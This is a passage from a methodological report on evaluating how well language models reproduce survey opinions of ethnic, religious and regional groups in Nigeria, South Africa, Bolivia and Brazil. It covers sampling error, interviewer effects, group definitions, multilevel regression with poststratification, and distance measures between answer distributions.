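Province matters more than race on some political questions. Lefko-Everett found that province was the strongest influence on people's confidence in the coalition government, ahead of party preference, income and urban or rural residence. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.9 in the Western Cape and 2.2 in KwaZulu-Natal, the Zulu heartland. This fits the study of 95 countries that found cultural distance between regions predicted conflict better than distance between ethnic groups. But race divides people more than province does on trust in other ethnic groups. Visser's figures range from 19% in KwaZulu-Natal to 42% in Limpopo, a gap of 23 points, compared with 36 points between races.

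City dwellers and rural people, by contrast, barely differ on several questions. Trust in other ethnic groups is 32% in rural areas and 30% in urban ones. *South Africans endorse open trade, greater African voice in international affairs* (Mpako and Ndoma, 2025), which uses the same 1,600 interviews, reports that 61% of South Africans prefer open trade to protecting local producers, with nearly equal support in cities (61%) and rural areas (62%). Support varies much more with education, from 46% among people with primary education or less to 68% among those with education beyond secondary school. But city dwellers are ten percentage points more likely than rural people to see China's influence as positive, and they mix much more with people of other races.

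When asked what divides the country most, 35% of South Africans chose the gap between rich and poor, 22% chose political parties and 13% chose race, half the share that chose race in 2017. But wealth and race overlap heavily. The average household headed by a white person has almost five times the income of the average household headed by a Black person, so people who name the gap between rich and poor may also be thinking of race. The Reconciliation Barometer's finding that poverty is the biggest barrier to reconciliation doesn't show which of the two people have in mind.

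The two 2025 surveys also give opposite impressions of national unity, although the same institute led the fieldwork for both. In the Reconciliation Barometer, 80% agreed that people should see themselves as South Africans first and stop thinking in terms of their group. In Afrobarometer, only 16% felt more South African than members of their ethnic group, while 26% put the ethnic group first and 58% felt both equally. People could easily agree with the Reconciliation Barometer's statement, whereas Afrobarometer had them choose between these options. A model could therefore match one result and fail on the other, even if South Africans' views were the same in both surveys.

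### Bolivia

In Bolivia, even the size of the main group is in dispute. The 2001 census put the Indigenous share of people aged 15 and over at 62%, and the 2012 census put it at 41%. Births, deaths and migration can't shrink a group that fast, so the most likely cause is a change in the census question. In 2001, census takers asked people whether they considered themselves to belong to one of several named peoples, including the Quechua, Aymara and Guaraní. In 2012, they asked people whether, as Bolivians, they belonged to an "Indigenous native peasant" nation or people, and only then which one. A shopkeeper in La Paz with Aymara parents might well identify as Aymara but not as a peasant. The political mood had also changed, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the wording.

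Neither census included "mestizo" (a person of mixed descent) as an answer. The AmericasBarometer includes it alongside "white", "Indigenous" and "Black", and only about a fifth of Bolivians chose "Indigenous" in its rounds of the late 2000s. Many people evidently think of themselves as both mestizo and Quechua or Aymara, and their answer depends on what the interviewer asks.

How a survey asks about identity affects the measured gap in opinion between Indigenous and other Bolivians, as well as the number counted as Indigenous. In a hypothetical group of 100 Bolivians, 20 call themselves Indigenous however the question is put, 40 name an Indigenous people when shown a list but choose "mestizo" if they can, and 40 never identify as Indigenous. If 80% of the first group, 50% of the second and 40% of the third agree with a statement, then with the list, 60% of "Indigenous" people agree and 40%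 of the rest, a gap of 20 points. With the mestizo option, the figures are 80% and 45%, a gap of 35 points. The national figure is 52% both times because nobody's opinion has changed. Any claim about what Indigenous Bolivians think is therefore incomplete unless it states the question used to identify them.

Bolivia's regions are easier to define. The western highlands and valleys, home to most Aymara and Quechua speakers, include La Paz, Oruro, Potosí and Cochabamba. The eastern lowlands, centred on the city of Santa Cruz, are home to smaller Indigenous groups, such as the Guaraní and Chiquitano, and many migrants from the highlands. Region and Indigenous identity therefore overlap only partly. Neither matches the divide between city and countryside. For example, El Alto, a city of roughly a million people beside La Paz, is largely Aymara.

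The World Values Survey interviewed about 2,000 Bolivians in 2017 and recorded their ethnicity and region, so its data could show how much values differ by each. Without that breakdown, the clearest evidence of a regional divide is the July 2006 referendum on giving more autonomy to the country's nine departments. About 42% of voters nationally were in favour, but support was about 71% in Santa Cruz and 74% in Beni, both in the lowlands, compared with 27% in La Paz and 25% in Oruro. A model that gave the national figure for any of these four departments would have been wrong by at least 15 points.

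That vote is now twenty years old, and referendums are a poor guide to how divided people are in general because governments hold them on matters that people are fighting over. This one doesn't show what highlanders and lowlanders agree on. Voters were also deciding about money and power, since Santa Cruz is rich in farmland and the lowlands have gas. The result therefore doesn't show that the two regions differ in their deeper values.

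The more recent *Pulso de la democracia* (Lupu, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports on 41,524 interviews in 26 countries of the Americas, including Bolivia and Brazil. Across Latin America and the Caribbean, 59% agreed that democracy is better than any other form of government, and agreement was higher among older, richer and better-educated people. These results are averages for the whole region, so schooling and wealth probably, but not certainly, divide Bolivians on democracy too.

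### Brazil

Brazil was overwhelmingly Catholic a few decades ago, but by the 2022 census only 56.7% of people aged ten and over were Catholic. Another 26.9% were evangelical, a term Brazilians use for Protestants of all kinds, and 9.3% had no religion. The census also counted 45.3% of Brazilians as *pardo*, or mixed-race, 43.5% as white and 10.2% as Black.

In Pew's 2024 survey, at least half of Brazilian adults wanted the Bible to have a great deal of influence on the country's laws. The share was 58% among Christians and 34% among people with no religion (Silver et al.). Non-religious Brazilians were about twice as likely to want this as Christians in Spain, at 16%. Many Brazilians who leave the church evidently stay closer to its politics than the word "unaffiliated" suggests.

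The category "Christians" combines Catholics and evangelicals, and the division between them is probably the more important one. About a third of Brazil's Catholics and evangelicals are evangelical. The 58% of Christians who want the Bible to have great influence could therefore reflect 58% support in both groups, or 50% among Catholics and 75% among evangelicals. Evangelical churches and politicians campaign hard on moral questions, which makes the second more plausible, but the pooled figure fits both equally well. An average for a religious group can hide divisions just as a national average can.

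Frequency of prayer shows differences in values that religious affiliation doesn't. Among Brazilians who pray at least daily, 30% think it very important that the president has strong religious beliefs, twice the share among those who pray less. The national figure of 27% is close to the first group's because most Brazilians pray daily. Views also differ by age, with 55% of Brazilians aged 50 and over thinking that being a Christian is very important to being truly Brazilian, compared with 35% of those under 35.

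Religious nationalism in Brazil also varies with income and political ideology. Silver and colleagues count as religious nationalists those who belong to the country's main religion and take a strongly religious position on four questions about identity, leaders and law. They make up 13% of Brazilians overall. The share is 17% among people with incomes at or below the median and 9% among those above it, and it is 18% on the political right and 8% on the left. These gaps are real, but at least four out of five people in each group are not religious nationalists.

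In Brazil, 86% of people agree that religion does good, and the figure falls only to 78% among those who pray less than once a day. Brazilians are divided much more over what the state should do about religion than over whether religion is worth having.

Brazil's regional differences are clearest in elections. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the 2022 presidential runoff with 51% of the vote, taking 69% in the poorer Northeast and 38% in the South. People vote for many reasons besides values, so this is weaker evidence than a survey question would be. Race seems to matter less for values in Brazil than ethnicity does in South Africa, where ethnicity helped predict the answers to far more questions in Desmet and colleagues' data. Race and region are also hard to separate, since the Northeast has a larger share of Black and mixed-race people than the South.

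### Which divisions matter most, and whether they coincide

The between-group share makes it possible to compare questions across countries. The figures below are calculated from the survey results above, with each question treated as having two answers. The calculations use the 38% Muslim share that Pew's results imply for Nigeria, the racial mix in Afrobarometer for South Africa, and a population that is 9% unaffiliated and otherwise Christian for Brazil.

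| Country | Question | Groups | Widest gap | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Quran should greatly influence the law | Religion | 42 points | 19% |
| Nigeria | Can be a Muslim state and a democracy | Religion | 24 points | 6% |
| South Africa | State should stop using race categories | Race | 33 points | 5% |
| South Africa | Government treats my group unfairly | Race | 35 points | 3% |
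| Brazil | Bible should greatly influence the law | Religion | 24 points | 2% |
| Nigeria | Bible should greatly influence the law | Religion | 8 points | 0.6% |
| South Africa | Representative workforce a priority | Race | 7 points | 0.2% |

On the question about the Quran's influence, a fifth of the disagreement is between the two religions, nearly 20 times the average share that Desmet and colleagues found between Nigeria's ethnic groups. The other four-fifths is within the religions, since 41% of Muslims did not want the Quran to have a great deal of influence.

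Nigeria and Brazil each have a question with a 24-point gap between groups, but the between-group share is about three times as large in Nigeria because its Muslim and Christian populations are both large. Nigeria's national figure falls between the two groups and fits neither well. Brazil has few unaffiliated people, so its national figure stays close to the Christian one and almost all of the error falls on the minority. South Africa is like Brazil in this respect. A low between-group share can therefore accompany a very large error about a small group, as it does for Coloured South Africans on unfair treatment.

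On this evidence, religion is the most important division in Nigeria, at least on questions about the state and the law. In South Africa, race matters most on questions about apartheid and fair treatment, but province matters more for confidence in the government, and schooling matters more than residence for views on trade. Brazilians divide over the place of religion in public life by age and how devout they are, as well as by religious affiliation. The evidence for Bolivia is too thin to rank the divisions, but the autonomy vote suggests that region may matter most on questions of who should govern.

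The countries also differ in how closely their social divisions overlap. In Nigeria, religion, region and ethnicity mostly line up, so knowing that a Nigerian is Muslim allows a fair guess at their region and ethnicity, though the Yoruba and the Middle Belt are large exceptions. In South Africa, race is linked to income but is a weaker guide to language or province. A white South African may speak Afrikaans or English at home, and a Black South African may live in the Western Cape or KwaZulu-Natal, two provinces with very different levels of confidence in the government. In Bolivia, Indigenous identity is more common in the highlands but reaches well into the lowlands and the cities. In Brazil, Catholics and evangelicals live side by side in every region, and often in the same family, so region is a poor guide to which church, if any, a Brazilian attends.

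## How well surveys measure groups within a country

Only 67 Asian South Africans answered the Afrobarometer questions on trust and unfair treatment. Small groups often have so few respondents because survey teams choose a sample size large enough to describe the country as a whole. A group that makes up 3% of the population then supplies about 3% of the interviews.

### Sampling error in small groups

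The 2018 World Values Survey in Nigeria had 1,237 respondents, including 311 Hausa, 311 Yoruba, 187 Igbo and 32 Fulani. If a sample is random, its result will fall within a known distance of the true figure 95 times out of 100. This distance is the 95% margin of error. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people,

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

When a group splits evenly on a question, the margin of error is 5.6 percentage points for the Hausa, 7.2 for the Igbo and 17.3 for the Fulani.

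The real margins are wider because the survey's interviewers went to a limited number of places and questioned several people in each, rather than using a simple random sample. World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* describes this design as a multi-stage cluster sample. The data file has codes for up to 120 settlements, or about ten interviews per settlement. Afrobarometer conducts eight interviews in each area to keep costs down, according to its *Sampling principles and weighting*.

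Neighbours tend to think alike, so a tenth interview in the same village adds less information than one somewhere new. If each place supplies *m* members of a group, and the correlation between neighbours' answers is *ρ*, the variance of the result grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With ten interviews per place and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 187 Igbo provide as much information as 98 people chosen independently. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the actual value will be higher on questions on which regions differ. Groups that live scattered among others lose less information, because few of their members in the sample come from the same place.

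| | Respondents | Margin, simple random sample | Margin, clustered sample | Average distance of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Nigerians | 1,237 | 2.8 points | 3.8 points | 0.01 |
| Hausa | 311 | 5.6 points | 7.7 points | 0.02 |
| Yoruba | 311 | 5.6 points | 7.7 points | 0.02 |
| Igbo | 187 | 7.2 points | 9.9 points | 0.03 |
| Fulani | 32 | 17.3 points | 23.9 points | 0.07 |

The last column shows how sampling error affects a language model's score. Suppose a group splits evenly on a yes-or-no question and the model's estimate is exactly 50%. The sample will usually show a different share, such as 47% or 54%, so the model will appear to be wrong. In a simple random sample, this apparent error averages about 0.4 ÷ √*n*, which is 0.03 for the Igbo and 0.07 for the Fulani. The error is larger for questions with more options. If answers to a ten-point question are spread evenly,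 a perfect model will appear to be off by 0.09 for the Igbo and 0.21 for the Fulani, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares).

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. The Fulani would therefore rank as the worst-served group even if the model described every group perfectly. To avoid this, researchers can calculate the distance a perfect model would show for each group and compare the real model's distance with it.

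Comparisons between groups are even less certain. Assuming simple random sampling, the margin of error on the difference between the Hausa and the Igbo is about 9 points. Nigeria's FST of 1.0% corresponds to a gap of about 10 points between two groups of equal size, so this survey could barely detect a typical difference.

Chance also inflates FST. Even if several groups held identical views, a sample would give an FST of about (number of groups − 1) ÷ (number of respondents), unless the researcher corrected for it. Desmet and colleagues had an average of 1,497 respondents per country. At that sample size, chance would add about 0.3 percentage points with five groups, as in their Nigerian data, and 1.1 points with 18 groups, which is nearly as much as the average FST they report for all 76 countries.

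### Who counts as a member of a group

Researchers have to decide what an ethnic group is before they can count its members. Desmet and colleagues define groups by language in much of Africa and by race in Latin America. In Zambia, the survey's own ethnic categories put 99.5% of respondents in a single group, "Black", but those respondents speak 18 languages at home. Everyone in the Venezuelan sample speaks Spanish, so grouping them by language would have shown no divisions. For each country, Desmet and colleagues chose whichever variable came closer to two standard classifications of ethnic groups, so that the choice didn't depend on their own judgement.

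Language is an imperfect guide to ethnicity even in Africa. In Afrobarometer's *Summary of results for Nigeria, 2020*, 14.7% of people identify as Igbo but only 9.5% speak mainly Igbo at home. Coding by language would therefore misclassify at least a third of the Igbo. It would also overcount the Hausa, because more people speak Hausa (30.9%) than identify as Hausa (28.0%).

Surveys that ask people to name their own group produce a very long list of labels. Caughey, Johnston and Lieberman (2025), in *Ethnicity and Climate Dissensus in Africa*, matched Afrobarometer's labels by hand to a shorter list of politically relevant groups, but about 7% of the labels had no match. The World Values Survey file for Nigeria puts 269 people, more than a fifth of the sample, under "Others". This category combines people from different groups, so a model's answers can't be compared with the views of any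 one of them.

Merging groups gives larger samples but can hide the smaller group's views. Combining the Hausa and Fulani, as writers on Nigeria often do, gives 343 respondents and a margin of error of 5.3 points. But nine in ten of those respondents are Hausa, so the result would be a very poor measure of Fulani views.

The same problem affects mixed and Indigenous identities, as Bolivia's censuses showed, and the distinction between urban and rural areas. The World Values Survey classified 49% of its Nigerian respondents as urban in 2018, while Afrobarometer classified 42% as urban two years later. Of the 629 people classified as rural in the World Values Survey, at least 363 live in a place listed in the same file as a town, city or administrative centre. Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2025) notes that countries use different criteria for "urban" and asks partners to report theirs.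 A comparison of urban Nigerians with urban South Africans may therefore compare two different kinds of place.

### Who gets into the sample

Even a group's measured size can depend on the survey. The Yoruba make up 25.1% of the World Values Survey's Nigerian respondents and 18.7% of Afrobarometer's. Most of that gap is probably geographic, since the six mainly Yoruba states of the south-west supplied 24.7% of the World Values Survey's interviews and have 20.1% of the weight in Afrobarometer. Estimates of the Muslim share also vary, from the 38% implied by Pew's results to 48% in Afrobarometer's sample and the asylum agency's 56%.

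Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose measuring how well a sample matches a population as 1 minus the total variation distance between the two sets of group shares, so a perfect match scores 1. If we treat Afrobarometer's shares as the true ones and sort Nigerians into Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Fulani and everyone else, the World Values Survey scores 0.93. This score is high even though the survey has fewer than half as many Fulani as it should (2.6% instead of 5.6%). Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting the loss of precision from reweighting alongside the index, because having too few people from a group reduces precision far more than having too many.

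Surveys miss some places. Afrobarometer excludes or replaces areas of armed conflict case by case, and doesn't interview people in prisons, barracks or student dormitories. In its 2020 survey, Borno, the state at the centre of the Boko Haram insurgency, made up 3.0% of the interviews but 1.0% of the weighted sample. The World Values Survey file lists nobody from Ebonyi, a mostly Igbo state. Weighting can make other Igbo respondents count for more, but it can't show whether people in Ebonyi would have given the same answers.

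### Language and the interviewer

The World Values Survey also records the language of each interview. Only 40 interviews were in Igbo, so at least 147 of the 187 Igbo respondents answered in another language, probably English in most cases. The questionnaire had no Fulani version. Afrobarometer's rule is to translate its questionnaire for any language group likely to reach 5% of the sample, preferably with no more than six translations. Fulani is the main home language of 4.2% of Nigerians, just below that threshold, and Afrobarometer's 2020 survey didn't offer it either.

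People also adjust their answers depending on who is asking. Adida, Ferree and colleagues (2016), in *Who's Asking?*, collected data on the ethnicity of more than 1,100 Afrobarometer interviewers in 14 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa. Respondents whose interviewer came from another ethnic group tended to give more socially acceptable answers. In Kenya, 35% of these respondents said they trusted other ethnic groups, compared with 26% of those whose interviewer shared their ethnicity.

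Most of these effects were modest, but between Black and white South Africans they were up to ten times larger. In one survey, 45% of white respondents with a Black interviewer said life was better than under apartheid, compared with 17% of those with a white interviewer. This 28-point gap is wider than most of the racial gaps in the 2025 South African surveys. A larger sample wouldn't reduce it, because it isn't due to chance.

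Afrobarometer doesn't assign interviewers at random, so the two sets of respondents may have differed in other ways. It tries to give respondents an interviewer who speaks their language, and 82% of Xhosa respondents had a Xhosa interviewer. Adida and colleagues allowed for region, schooling and the size of each group, and most results also held when they compared only interviews by the same interviewer. This makes it fairly likely that the interviewer's ethnicity caused the differences, though the study can't show which answers are closer to what people privately think.

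Having an outsider as interviewer had its largest average effect on whether people said the government treats their ethnic group unfairly, the question on which Coloured South Africans were 31 points above the national figure. People were less likely to report unfair treatment to an outsider. Members of small groups are also more likely to be interviewed by one, so surveys may understate their grievances. A language model could then score lower for describing a minority more accurately than the survey did.

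### Whether a question means the same to everyone

Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people who hold the same view have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to. Suppose 60% of each group supports a policy, but the question is confusing in one group's language and a fifth of that group's supporters answer "no". The survey will show 60% support in one group and 48% in the other, a gap of 12 points that comes entirely from the wording.

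To keep translation from changing a question's meaning, Afrobarometer has translators first discuss the purpose of each question. A separate team, which hasn't seen the original, then translates the draft back, and the two teams compare the results before interviewers try out the questions. Some words, such as "democracy", remain difficult. Interviewers read it in the national language, such as English, even when the rest of the interview is in a local one, and translate it only if the respondent doesn't understand. This keeps the word the same for nearly everyone, but people may still understand it differently.

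Researchers can test for invariance when several questions measure one attitude. They check first that the questions go together in every group, then that each question tracks the attitude equally strongly across groups, and finally that people with the same attitude in different groups give the same average answer. Comparing the groups' averages is safe only if all three conditions hold. The test needs several questions and far more than 32 people per group, but most scores for language models treat each question separately. A model that answers in English may therefore differ from Hausa respondents partly because the Hausa question had a slightly different meaning.

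### Remedies and their costs

Combining several rounds of a survey is the simplest way to get more respondents. Afrobarometer's *Nigeria Round 7 summary of results* reports 1,600 interviews in 2017, and the 2020 round had 1,599. If the Fulani were 5.6% of both samples, pooling would raise the number of Fulani respondents from about 90 to 180 and cut the margin of error from 10.4 points to 7.3, before allowing for clustering.

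Pooling survey rounds from different years gives a result that describes no particular year. Among the youngest South African adults, the share who wanted to stop talking about restitution fell by 23 points between 2016 and 2025, so an average of the two years would be off by more than 11 points for each. Pooling also works only for repeated questions, which make up about two-thirds of an Afrobarometer questionnaire, and only if the rounds covered the same population. According to the survey catalogue of IHSN, an international network for household surveys, the 1990 World Values Survey in Nigeria reached only urban areas and rural areas within 100 kilometres of a town. Combining it with the 2018 survey would mix changes in opinion with differences in the population covered.

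Oversampling means interviewing more people from a small group, then giving each of them less weight in the national figure. Afrobarometer occasionally does this for politically significant groups. If 300 of the 1,237 Nigerian interviews had been with Fulani, the margin of error for the Fulani would have been 5.7 percentage points instead of 17.3. The national margin would have risen only from 2.8 to 3.0, and the Hausa margin from 5.6 to 6.3.

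That is a small statistical drawback, but finding the respondents is expensive. If one Nigerian in 18 is Fulani, interviewers who chose households at random would have to approach about 5,400 households to find 300 Fulani. They could go to mainly Fulani areas instead, but they would miss the Fulani who live among other groups and may well hold different views.

#### Multilevel regression with poststratification

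Political scientists often use a statistical model, usually multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), to get more information from the interviews they already have. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes the method in two steps.

The first step is a multilevel regression, which predicts people's answers from characteristics such as age, sex, schooling, region and ethnic group. For small groups it borrows information from everyone else. In the simplest case, the estimate for a group is

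estimate = *b* × group's sample share + (1 − *b*) × national share, where *b* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *k* is the variance of answers within groups divided by the variance between groups. If a country splits about evenly on a statement and groups typically differ from the national share by 10 points, *k* is roughly 0.25 ÷ 0.1² = 25. Suppose 70% of a group's respondents agree with the statement, compared with 50% nationally. The estimate for the group is 68% if it has 187 respondents, as the Igbo do, and 61% if it has 32, as the Fulani do.

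The second step, poststratification, corrects for differences between the mix of people in the sample and the mix in the group. The researcher divides the group into cells, such as rural women under 30 with primary schooling, predicts the answer in each cell, and averages the predictions using each cell's true share of the group. Suppose 70% of a group's city dwellers agree and 45% of its rural members do. A sample that is 80% urban gives a raw figure of 65%, but if the group is 60% urban, the corrected figure is 60%.

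*Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) explains that the regression step in MRP reduces the noise in small samples, while poststratification corrects bias from unrepresentative ones. But the regression also pulls unusual groups towards the average, which can favour a language model that ignores group differences. If 70% of Fulani agree but the national average is 50%, the estimate for Fulani will tend to be about 61%, and a model that repeats the national average will appear to be 11 points wrong instead of 20.

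The 2021 paper also states an assumption behind estimates for small areas, which is that once we know people's characteristics, knowing where they live doesn't help further in predicting their opinions. The equivalent for ethnic groups would be that a Hausa and an Igbo of the same age, religion and schooling answer alike, but whether they do is what a researcher wants to find out. The assumption also looks doubtful. Caughey and colleagues used multilevel models on answers about climate change from 40,269 people in 29 African countries, and adjusting for individual characteristics did little to reduce the differences between ethnic groups. Those differences were much larger across regions than within them, so a regression for African countries should include region as well as ethnicity.

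Most MRP studies also estimate one question at a time, according to *Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025). Separate estimates of support for sharia and for democracy, for instance, can't show how many Nigerian Muslims support both. Goplerud and Auslen extend the method to several questions at once. In their test on American data, adding each place's earlier levels of party support also improved the estimates considerably.

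The main obstacle for Nigeria is that neither of its last two censuses included questions on religion or ethnicity. Poststratification requires counts of people with each combination of characteristics. *Bounding MrP* proposes a way to bound an estimate when these detailed counts are missing, but Nigeria lacks even the totals for each religion and ethnic group. Brazil is much better placed because its 2022 census recorded both race and religion.

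## Matching the mean, the commonest answer or the whole distribution

Even with a perfect survey, researchers would still have to choose whether a model should reproduce the average answer, the most common answer or the share of people choosing each option. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies. Five report accuracy, three report a squared difference from the human average, four report a distance between distributions, and the rest use other measures or none.

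The differences are easier to see in an invented country with two groups of equal size, A and B, who answer a question on a four-point scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Group B | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 3.6 |
| Nation | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% | 2.5 |

The variance of the national answers (their average squared distance from the mean) is 1.65. Each group's mean is 1.1 from the national mean, so 1.1² = 1.21 of the variance lies between the groups and the remaining 0.44 lies within them. Few real questions divide a country this sharply. FST here is 0.35, about 30 times the average that Desmet and colleagues found between ethnic groups.

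Three imaginary models answer the question many times, sometimes as a member of Group A and equally often as a member of Group B:

- Model X answers 2 half the time and 3 half the time, whichever group it answers as.
- Model Y gives the national shares, 35/15/15/35, whichever group it answers as.
- Model Z gives B's answers when it answers as A, and A's answers when it answers as B.

### The average and the commonest answer

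Mean matching scores a model by the distance between its average answer and the population's. All three models average 2.5, the same as the population, so all three get a perfect national score. Yet 70% of the people in this country chose 1 or 4, and Model X never gives either answer. Mean matching can't distinguish a country of moderates from one split into two opposed camps, because both can have the same average.

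Matching the mean treats the answer options as numbers with equal steps between them. This is doubtful for "agree" and "strongly agree", and impossible for some questions, such as one that asked South Africans what divides their country most. Their answers included wealth, political parties and race, which cannot be averaged.

Accuracy on the most common answer is the share of questions on which the model's top answer matches the population's. It also works for unordered options. But in the invented nation, options 1 and 4 tie, so one extra respondent could change the "correct" answer from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Scoring each group separately removes the tie, but a model that always answered 1 as a member of A and 4 as a member of B would then be fully accurate, even though 30% of each group gave some other answer.

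Some researchers instead check a model's answers against those of individual respondents, which favors models that always give the most common answer. A model that always answers 1 agrees with 35% of the nation. Model Y, which draws its answers from the true national shares, agrees with a randomly chosen person only 29% of the time (0.35² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.35²), so it scores lower even though it describes the public correctly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that reproducing a group's overall spread of answers is much easier for models than guessing what an individual said, so a model's success with the group is not evidence that it can predict individuals.

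### Distances between whole distributions

Distribution matching compares the model's share for every option with the population's share. If *p* stands for people's shares and *q* for the model's, the simplest measure is

total variation distance = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + |*p*₃ − *q*₃| + …)

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Model X is off by 35 points on each of the four options, so its distance from the national distribution is ½ × 4 × 0.35 = 0.70. This is also the model's largest error in the share of answers that fall in any set of options. It makes that error on options 1 and 4, which 70% of people chose and Model X never chooses.

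*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 20 datasets including Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, uses total variation distance, partly because it is easy to interpret. It converts the distance into a score for how much better a model does than a guess that gives every option an equal share. This matters for divided publics, because such a guess can come close to their answers by luck. A guess of 25% for every option is only 0.20 from the invented nation, much closer than Model X.

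Total variation distance does not depend on the order of the options. If a model reproduces Group A's answers except that it moves 20% of the group from option 1 to option 2, the distance is 0.20. The distance is the same if the model moves them to option 4 instead, even though this turns strong supporters into strong opponents.

Jensen-Shannon divergence starts from an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

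KL(*p*, *q*) = *p*₁ log₂(*p*₁ ÷ *q*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(*p*₂ ÷ *q*₂) + …

KL becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to an option that somebody chose, as Model X does. To avoid this, the Jensen-Shannon version compares both distributions with their average, *m*:

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ KL(*q*, *m*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1, and Model X is 0.49 from the nation. Like total variation distance, it ignores the order of the options, but it penalizes a model more for choosing answers that nobody gives. Moving 20% of Group A to option 2 produces a divergence of 0.04, and moving them to option 4 produces 0.11. The second figure is higher because nobody in Group A chose option 4, and it would be the same if option 4 were next to option 1. Some studies report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) explains, is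 the square root of the divergence. A divergence of 0.11 is a distance of 0.33, so a reader who confuses the two could think a model is three times worse than it is.

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, does use the order. Imagine each distribution as piles of earth along the answer scale. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. For evenly spaced options, the calculation adds up the gaps between the running totals:

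Wasserstein distance = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + |*P*₃ − *Q*₃| + …

where *P*₂, for example, is the share of people who chose option 1 or 2. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of steps on the scale, which is three here, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Moving 20% of Group A to option 2 then gives 0.07, and moving them to option 4 gives 0.20. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers this measure to KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence because its survey answers are ordered, and Liu and colleagues' country scores rest on the same idea.

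The drawback is that it is lenient towards models that stay in the middle. To match the nation, 70% of Model X's answers need to move outwards by only one step, so its distance is 0.23. Model X would get a respectable-looking country score of 0.77 without ever giving either of the country's two main answers.

Like the mean, Wasserstein distance can give the same result for different distributions. When all the probability has to move in the same direction, the distance equals the difference between the two averages. This happens when Models X and Y answer as Group A, because both models' answers have to shift towards option 1 to match the group's. Both distances are 1.1 steps, or 0.37 after rescaling. Total variation distance does distinguish the models, giving 0.70 for Model X and 0.40 for Model Y.

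| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means from the nation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the nation | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from the nation | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance from the nation | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from each group | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from each group | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
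| Wasserstein distance from each group | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

A sensible compromise is to choose the distance measure by question type. *Reward Model Perspectives* uses Wasserstein distance for ordered options and Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two with equal weight. The average reflects both kinds of error but doesn't show which kind a model made.

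### National shares do not determine group shares

Distribution matching detects the mismatch in Model X that mean matching missed. But it still gives perfect scores to Models Y and Z, although Model Y is 0.40 away from each group and Model Z swaps the two groups. A better distance measure would not fix this, because national shares don't show how each group answered.

Each national share is a weighted sum of the group shares, so many sets of group answers can produce it. In the invented country, the share for option 1 would still be 35% if the two groups swapped answers, or if 35% of each group chose it. One group's answers to a four-option question have three unknown shares, since the fourth is whatever remains. Two groups therefore have six unknowns, but the national result gives only three equations. With five groups, as in Desmet and colleagues' Nigerian data, there are fifteen unknowns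 and still three equations.

The national share limits what a large group's share can be, but it may not limit a small group's share at all. If a group makes up a fraction *w* of the population and the national share is *p*, the group's share must lie between (*p* − (1 − *w*)) ÷ *w* and *p* ÷ *w*, and between 0 and 1. For example, when half of a country supports a statement, support must be between 37.5% and 62.5% in a group that makes up 80% of the population, as Black South Africans do. In a group that makes up 7%, like the Coloured respondents in Afrobarometer's South African sample, support could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

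The one safe inference from national scores to groups is that a model's distance from the nation is never greater than the weighted average of its distances from the groups. Pooling the model's answers can cancel errors about different groups, but it can't make them larger on average. A model that is 0.70 from the nation must therefore be at least 0.70 from some group. If a model is 0 from the nation, like Model Z, its errors about the groups may be small or may have cancelled.

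The harm from Model Y's approach depends on how far apart the groups are. Nigeria's average FST implies a gap of roughly 10 points between two equal-sized groups on a yes-or-no question, so a model that gives both groups the national share would be wrong by only about 5 points for each. On whether the Quran should have a great deal of influence on Nigerian law, it would be wrong by about 26 points for Muslims and 16 for Christians. A similar contrast appears in Asia, where *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with surveys from 12 countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities.

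Researchers can avoid the cancelling by scoring groups separately and then averaging the scores. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,420 subpopulations in 59 countries in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They scored a model on each subpopulation as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its answers and the subpopulation's, then averaged these scores for each country. On the invented question, this would give Model Y 0.78 and Model Z 0.28, whereas pooling the groups first gives both models 1.

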